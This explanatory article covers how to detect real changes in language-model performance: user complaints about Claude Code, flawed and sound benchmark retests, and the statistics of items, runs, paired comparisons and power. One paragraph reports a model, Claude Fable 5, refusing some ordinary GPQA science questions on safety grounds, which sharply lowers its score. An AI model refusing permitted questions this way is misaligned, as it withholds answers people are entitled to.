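At first, neither Anthropic's staff nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. A typical benchmark would have missed the second problem because it starts a new session for each task and never leaves a session idle for an hour. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a broader set of evaluations.

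Some users had collected a lot of evidence themselves. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group, analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions with more than 234,000 tool calls, according to the blog cozypet. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was ‘Nerfed’* (Okoth, 2026) cites an analysis of this size in which reasoning depth had fallen by about 67% by late February. The number of files the agent read before editing code had dropped from 6.6 to 2.0.

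Anthropic made the first of its three changes on 4 March, so none of them can explain a fall that had happened by late February. One possible cause is a feature called adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason. Another is a change in the work, since projects grow and users start to attempt harder tasks. Random error is small across thousands of sessions, but telling these explanations apart requires a control, such as running the same tasks under the old settings.

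OpenAI found evidence that changes in use matter when it investigated similar complaints about its coding agent, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no single large cause. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. A growing share of sessions used compaction, in which the model replaces a long conversation with a summary to free up space, and tests confirmed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Users had also connected more external tools. A user's success rate can therefore fall even if the company changes nothing.

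### A retest with different tasks

In April 2026, while Claude Code's users were still complaining, the team behind the coding benchmark BridgeBench said that Claude Opus 4.6 had been "nerfed", slang for deliberately weakened. Its accuracy on their hallucination test had dropped from 83.3% to 68.3% in about a week, and its rank had dropped from second to tenth.

Okoth reports that the earlier score came from 6 tasks and the later one from 30. The computer scientist Paul Calcraft compared results on the six tasks in both tests and found a drop from 87.6% to 85.4%. Most of that drop came from one additional fabrication, and BridgeBench had not repeated any runs. (The 83.3% and 87.6% probably come from two different ways of scoring the same six tasks.) If all tasks count equally, the model must have averaged roughly 65% on the 24 new tasks, so nearly all of the 15-point fall came from adding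 harder tasks.

The timing doesn't support the claim either. The retest took place shortly before 13 April. If Anthropic's account is right, the company had reversed the first two changes by then and had not yet made the third. The users' general complaint was justified, but this comparison wasn't evidence for it.

### Daily tests from outside

Running a fixed set of tasks on a schedule avoids BridgeBench's mistake. The company MarginLab runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of software engineering problems. In January 2026, its tracker showed a drop of about 4% over the past month, which MarginLab labelled statistically significant. In the resulting discussion on the forum Hacker News, a co-author of SWE-bench, a related benchmark, objected that running 50 tasks once a day was too little and recommended running 300 tasks 5 to 10 times a day.

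The tracker's threshold for a significant daily change was 14 points. This is close to what the usual formula gives for 50 tasks at a pass rate of 50%:

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.139

With that threshold, the tracker would miss a real drop of 14 points about half the time. But the formula treats each day's tasks as a new random sample. Since the tasks stay the same, differences in their difficulty cancel out and only the variation between runs matters. The next table shows what a test could detect if half of the variance lies between tasks (r = 0.5) and testers know precisely that the normal pass rate is 50%.

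| Schedule | Graded answers | Smallest drop with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one day | 50 | 14 points |
| 50 tasks a day for a week | 350 | 5.3 points |
| 50 tasks a day for 30 days | 1,500 | 2.6 points |
| 300 tasks, five runs in one day | 1,500 | 2.6 points |
| 300 tasks, ten runs in one day | 3,000 | 1.8 points |

These figures are optimistic because failures on the same day can share a cause, such as an overloaded server, and the runs then provide less information than independent ones. The normal pass rate is also an estimate, and one participant in the discussion objected that MarginLab seemed to ignore this uncertainty. If that estimate is based on as many answers as the new period, the smallest detectable drop is about 1.4 times as large as it would be if the normal pass rate were known exactly.

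A month of small daily tests yields as many answers as one day of large ones, but it can easily miss a short fault. In the same discussion, a member of the Claude Code team confirmed that an update on 26 January had introduced a fault in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. The team reversed the update on 28 January. The tracker's graph covered about three weeks, so a three-day fault would need to cut the pass rate by 28 points to lower the average by 4. The fault therefore probably explains only part of the drop.

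Even a reliable drop in score would not show what had changed. Feedbagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro* quotes MarginLab's policy of always testing the latest release of Claude Code with the newest model, so both can change while the tasks stay the same. The result also depends on where the tester sends the requests. During the 2025 routing fault, at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's cloud service went to the wrong servers, compared with 16% overall at the peak, so a daily test through Amazon would have missed the fault.

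Refusals can also affect benchmark scores. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Claude Fable 5, which declines some scientific questions for safety reasons. On GPQA Diamond, it scored 93.18% when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the questions it had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. If a company adjusted its safety filter, an outside test could show a large gain or loss with no change in what the main model knows.

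Outside testers can narrow down the cause by running the same tasks in several ways on the same day. If scores fall with the newest release of Claude Code but not with an older one, the tool is the likely cause. If an open model on the tester's own computer also does worse, the problem is probably in the test itself. If scores fall with every release and through the API, while the open model's scores stay steady, the company has probably changed either the weights or the way it runs them, but testers cannot tell which from these results.

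## How many items and runs a claim needs

A tester who suspects that a new prompt or model version has changed a model's answers needs many items to establish a change in accuracy, and many runs of a single item to establish a change in how the model answers it.

### Data noise and prediction noise

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, unseen set of similar questions. The tester wants to know the average success rate on that larger set. Building on this framework, Wang splits the variance of a grade into two parts:

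Total variance = data variance + prediction variance

μ(1 − μ) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the success probability of item i and μ is the average of pᵢ over all items. Data noise comes from differences in difficulty between items, and prediction noise comes from differences between runs of the same item. The share r in the earlier calculations is the data variance divided by the total variance.

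With N items and K runs of each, the standard error of the score is

SE = √[(data variance + prediction variance / K) / N]

Adding items reduces both parts of the error, while adding runs reduces only the second. For a model with 60% accuracy and r = 0.75 on 198 items, the standard error is 3.5 points with one run and 3.0 points with unlimited runs. Zhou and colleagues found a similar reduction on their programming problems, where unlimited runs would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for the typical model and by 23% at most.

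### Comparing two setups on the same items

Testers usually care about the difference between two scores. If both setups answer the same items, the tester can subtract the grades item by item. Items that are hard for one setup tend to be hard for the other, so much of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

Wang illustrates the gain with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and two models with about 50% accuracy. "Averaged" means each model answers every problem many times and the tester uses the model's average grade on each problem.

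| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Difference needed for p < 0.05 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one run | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged | 1–2 | 2–4 |

The last column gives the smallest *observed* difference that counts as significant. The true difference must be about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 3 to 6 points in the bottom row, for a test to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

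Wang's rule of thumb for paired comparisons with one run is that the standard error of the difference is about the same as that of a single score, √(μ(1 − μ)/N). This holds on many benchmarks.

Wang also finds that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging can help a lot. On MATH500, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. In one case, Wang used 500 software problems to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per problem, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging each problem's grades over five successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model) raised the difference to 3.5 standard errors.

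The small gains that Zhou and colleagues report are for single scores, so they don't conflict with this. The data variance of a single score reflects all the differences in difficulty between items, while that of a paired difference reflects only how much the shift varies from item to item, which is often small when the two setups are similar.

Lowering the temperature does not replace averaging over runs, because it can reduce prediction variance while increasing data variance. Miller gives the example of true-or-false items whose success probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 1, the data variance is 1/12 and the prediction variance is 1/6. With greedy decoding, the model always gets the items above 0.5 right and the others wrong, so the prediction variance is zero but the data variance is 1/4. The total is the same, but extra runs can no longer reduce it. Wang found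 a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of code understanding, where data noise was larger at temperature 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8.

### Two prompts on 198 items

If f is the share of items that flip between two setups and δ is the true difference in accuracy, the variance of the paired difference is f − δ² per item. Since δ² is usually tiny, the standard error of the measured difference over N items is about √(f/N).

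Suppose a tester runs the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond once under each of two prompts, and 5% of them flip, which is 10 items. The threshold for significance is then a net difference of about

1.96 × √10 ≈ 6.2 items

or 3 points. This is slightly optimistic, because the net difference between 10 flips is always an even number. A split of 8 to 2 gives a net difference of six but an exact p-value of 0.11. The tester needs 9 to 1, a net difference of eight items or 4 points.

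To plan a test, the tester also has to choose its power, the chance of detecting a real effect. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) derives the smallest effect that a paired test will detect 80% of the time at the usual significance level:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(f/N)

Solving for N gives the number of items:

N = 7.84 × f / δ²

With a flip rate of 10%, detecting a true effect of 2 points takes 7.84 × 0.10 / 0.02² = 1,960 items. Detecting an effect of 1 point takes four times as many, 7,840, because the formula divides by the square of the effect.

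| Flip rate | Smallest effect reliably detectable with 198 items | Items for a 3-point effect | Items for a 2-point effect | Items for a 1-point effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.4 points | 440 | 980 | 3,920 |
| 10% | 6.3 points | 870 | 1,960 | 7,840 |
| 20% | 8.9 points | 1,740 | 3,920 | 15,680 |

Wang's rule of thumb amounts to assuming a flip rate of μ(1 − μ), which is 24% for a model with 60% accuracy. That rate is reasonable for two different models but much too high for two similar prompts on one model.

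Even a large benchmark can have too few questions to reliably distinguish models with similar scores. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) found that four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten were too small to detect reliably, even with 12,032 questions.

### What extra runs can replace

The formulas for repeated runs show how much a tester would gain from averaging. The prediction variance of a paired difference is the average noise floor of the two setups, and the data variance is the excess flip rate minus δ². With K runs under each setup, the number of items for 80% power is therefore

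N = 7.84 × (excess − δ² + floor / K) / δ²

The next table applies this to a true effect of 2 points and a total flip rate of 10%, divided in two different ways.

| Noise floor | Excess flip rate | Items with 1 run | Items with 5 runs | Items with unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 1,950 | 700 | 380 |
| 2% | 8% | 1,950 | 1,640 | 1,560 |

When most flips are noise, five runs cut the number of items needed by almost two thirds. When most flips reflect real shifts in both directions, repeated runs hardly help, because the uncertainty comes from which questions happened to be in the benchmark. In either case, 198 items are too few to detect a 2-point effect reliably, however often the tester repeats them.

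The benefit of repeated runs varied widely in an analysis of MMLU-Pro by the job site Indeed, which compared answers with and without written reasoning, using five runs of each. For Gemma 3 12B on mathematics, reasoning helped consistently on particular questions, and five runs narrowed the confidence interval by only 3%. For Qwen3 8B, the differences between the two conditions were mostly random, and five runs narrowed the interval by 54%.

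Miller's general version of the formula has separate terms for the two models' prediction variances. In one example with 198 items, going from one run to ten lowers the smallest detectable effect from about 12.9 to 6.8 points. The published figures are 13.2 and 7.5 because the calculation uses a data variance of 1/9, although its stated assumptions give 1/12.

If the tester cares only about these 198 questions, data noise no longer matters and enough runs will detect any difference. Wang points out that even a tiny but consistent difference then becomes statistically significant, so the tester also has to decide how large a difference would matter.

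Likewise, extra items cannot replace runs when the claim is about a shift on a single item. Suppose a tester asks 10,000 history questions once under each prompt, and the answer to the treaty question flips. The other 9,999 questions give a precise flip rate, and reruns would show how much of it is noise. But the tester still has only one answer to the treaty question under each prompt. By the standard formula, detecting a fall in its success probability from 0.90 to 0.40 takes about 13 runs of that question under each prompt.

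### Questions that belong together

All these calculations treat items as independent, but many benchmarks contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all of them wrong, so ten such questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which allow for correlation within each group of related questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was three times the ordinary one.

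Survey statisticians use a formula called the design effect to estimate the loss. With m questions per group and a correlation of ρ between questions in the same group, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, which contains many variants of each school mathematics problem. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten templates supplied ten variants each. The correlation within templates was 0.74, so by the formula the 100 problems from ten templates were equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 51% of the time.

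The loss can also be small. Tasks from the same software project in SWE-bench Verified had a correlation of only about 0.04. In a paired comparison, the correlation that matters is between the *differences* within a group. When Kotawala allowed for correlation within MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects, six of the nine gaps were unresolved, up from four.

### A procedure for testing a suspected change

1. State which claim is at issue, and how large a change would matter. "The travel-agent prompt lowers accuracy on history questions by at least 2 points" is an accuracy effect, and the formula gives the number of items. "The prompt makes the model fail the treaty question" is an item-level shift. A knowledge change is possible only if the weights differ, and testing for one requires several ways of eliciting the same fact from both versions.

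2. Fix the items, the number of runs and the grading rule before looking at any answers. A tester who keeps adding runs until the result becomes significant will get too many false alarms. Kotawala describes tests that allow for repeated checking, at the price of a stricter threshold.

3. Measure the noise floor with at least three unchanged replicas of each setup, since a single pair can be unusually similar. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, rarely needed more than three repeats at temperature 0 with a fixed seed to predict a repeated average score to within a range of one point. Other setups need more. Potatmitis and colleagues calculated a minimum of nine for their reasoning methods.

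4. Randomize the order. Mixing requests from both setups prevents a busy server or a temporary fault from affecting only one of them. The requests should also go to the same provider. Blackwell and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 Turbo 90 times through each of two companies' services, and its average score was 83.3% on one and 84.0% on the other, a small but significant difference.

5. Use several wordings of each question. In an analysis of MMLU, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to items. It therefore recommends spending a budget on more items first and on more wordings once the items run out. Different wordings of one question form a group and do not count as separate items.

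6. Test the pairs. With one run per setup, McNemar's test is enough. With several, the tester should average each item's grades under each setup, subtract one average from the other, and calculate the standard error from the spread of these N differences. Treating every run as a separate item is a serious mistake. When Zhou and colleagues did this with five runs per problem, the intervals were about half as wide as they should have been for conclusions about new problems. The tester should also count unreadable replies. In Indeed's analysis, written reasoning seemed to cost Llama 3 8B 17 points in biology, but 31% of its replies with reasoning were in the wrong format, compared with 2% without.

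7. Correct for the number of tests. Comparing 20 prompts with a baseline under the Bonferroni correction takes about 1.9 times as many items per comparison as testing a single prompt. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used a similar correction in a search for many possible biases, and could reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points even with 1,000 to 2,000 pairs. Searching through items is more expensive still. To find any item among 198 whose success probability falls from 0.90 to 0.40, a tester needs roughly 35 to 40 runs of every item under each prompt, or about 14,000 to 16,000 answers.

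8. Rerun any item that stood out under both setups, and count only the new runs.

### Showing that nothing changed

To support a claim that two setups are equally accurate, a tester can use an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, such as 2 percentage points, and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy lies within that margin on either side of zero. A nonsignificant difference is not enough to support the claim, because the test may have been too small to detect a real difference.

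*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives a formula for the number of items:

N = [(1.645 + 0.842) × √f / margin]²

With a flip rate of 10% and a margin of 2 points, this comes to about 1,550 items. The paper describes this as 80% power if the true difference is zero, but the power is actually about 60% because the interval has to stay inside both ends of the margin. Replacing 0.842 with 1.282 gives 80% power and raises the requirement to about 2,140 items.

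### Small samples and limited budgets

The formulas so far rely on the normal approximation, which works poorly with few items. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated benchmarks with known true accuracies. With 100 items, the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer items. If a model gets 20 out of 20 right, the usual formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which here extend down to 84%.

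A very small comparison can reliably detect only large differences, whichever formula is used. In *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026), which considers a set of 60 tasks, significance requires six flips in the same direction, a change of 10 points. *PolyRoute* (2026) has only about 26 test items per language. If two systems disagree on a quarter of them, a gap must reach 34 points to be reliably detectable at the 1% level, so the benchmark does not rank systems by language. The software in *Qistas* (2026), a plan for testing models' fairness, labels any group of fewer than 25 pairs "insufficient sample" and reports only an interval.

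Cost often decides between items and runs. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per item that gives the most precise score for a given budget:

K = √[(prediction variance × cost of a new item) / (data variance × cost of an answer)]

If unused items are freely available, the best plan is to run each one once. On the benchmark studied, repeated runs become worthwhile when adding a new item takes more than about 3.5 times the resources of generating one answer, and five runs per item are best when it takes about 88 times. A pilot with two or three runs per item can be used to estimate the variances.

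Testers can also use fewer runs by not repeating every item equally often. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a method from the UK AI Security Institute that continues sampling where results are uncertain and stops where they are already precise. In an evaluation with 200 items and ten planned runs of each, it avoided 57% to 97% of the runs and reached equivalent overall conclusions. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divided a fixed total of 1,100 answers between new tasks and repeats. On a programming benchmark, this narrowed the confidence interval by a median of 31% compared with random sampling.

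### When one named item matters

A single success is sometimes enough. Wang observes that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. Such a success is strong evidence of ability because its prior probability is close to zero and a lucky guess is practically impossible. We would learn almost nothing from a failure on the same problem, because everyone would expect it. A correct answer to the treaty question is weaker evidence, because a model that guesses among its four options will be right a quarter of the time.

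An ordinary item can also matter for its own sake. If a hospital's assistant answers the same question about a drug dose every day, the hospital needs to know how reliably it answers that question, which its average accuracy in pharmacology doesn't show. The tester should therefore use all the available runs on that question instead of adding others. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1% takes 299 correct answers in a row. The runs should cover the range of wordings that staff use, and the hospital would have to repeat the test after each change to the model or its prompt.
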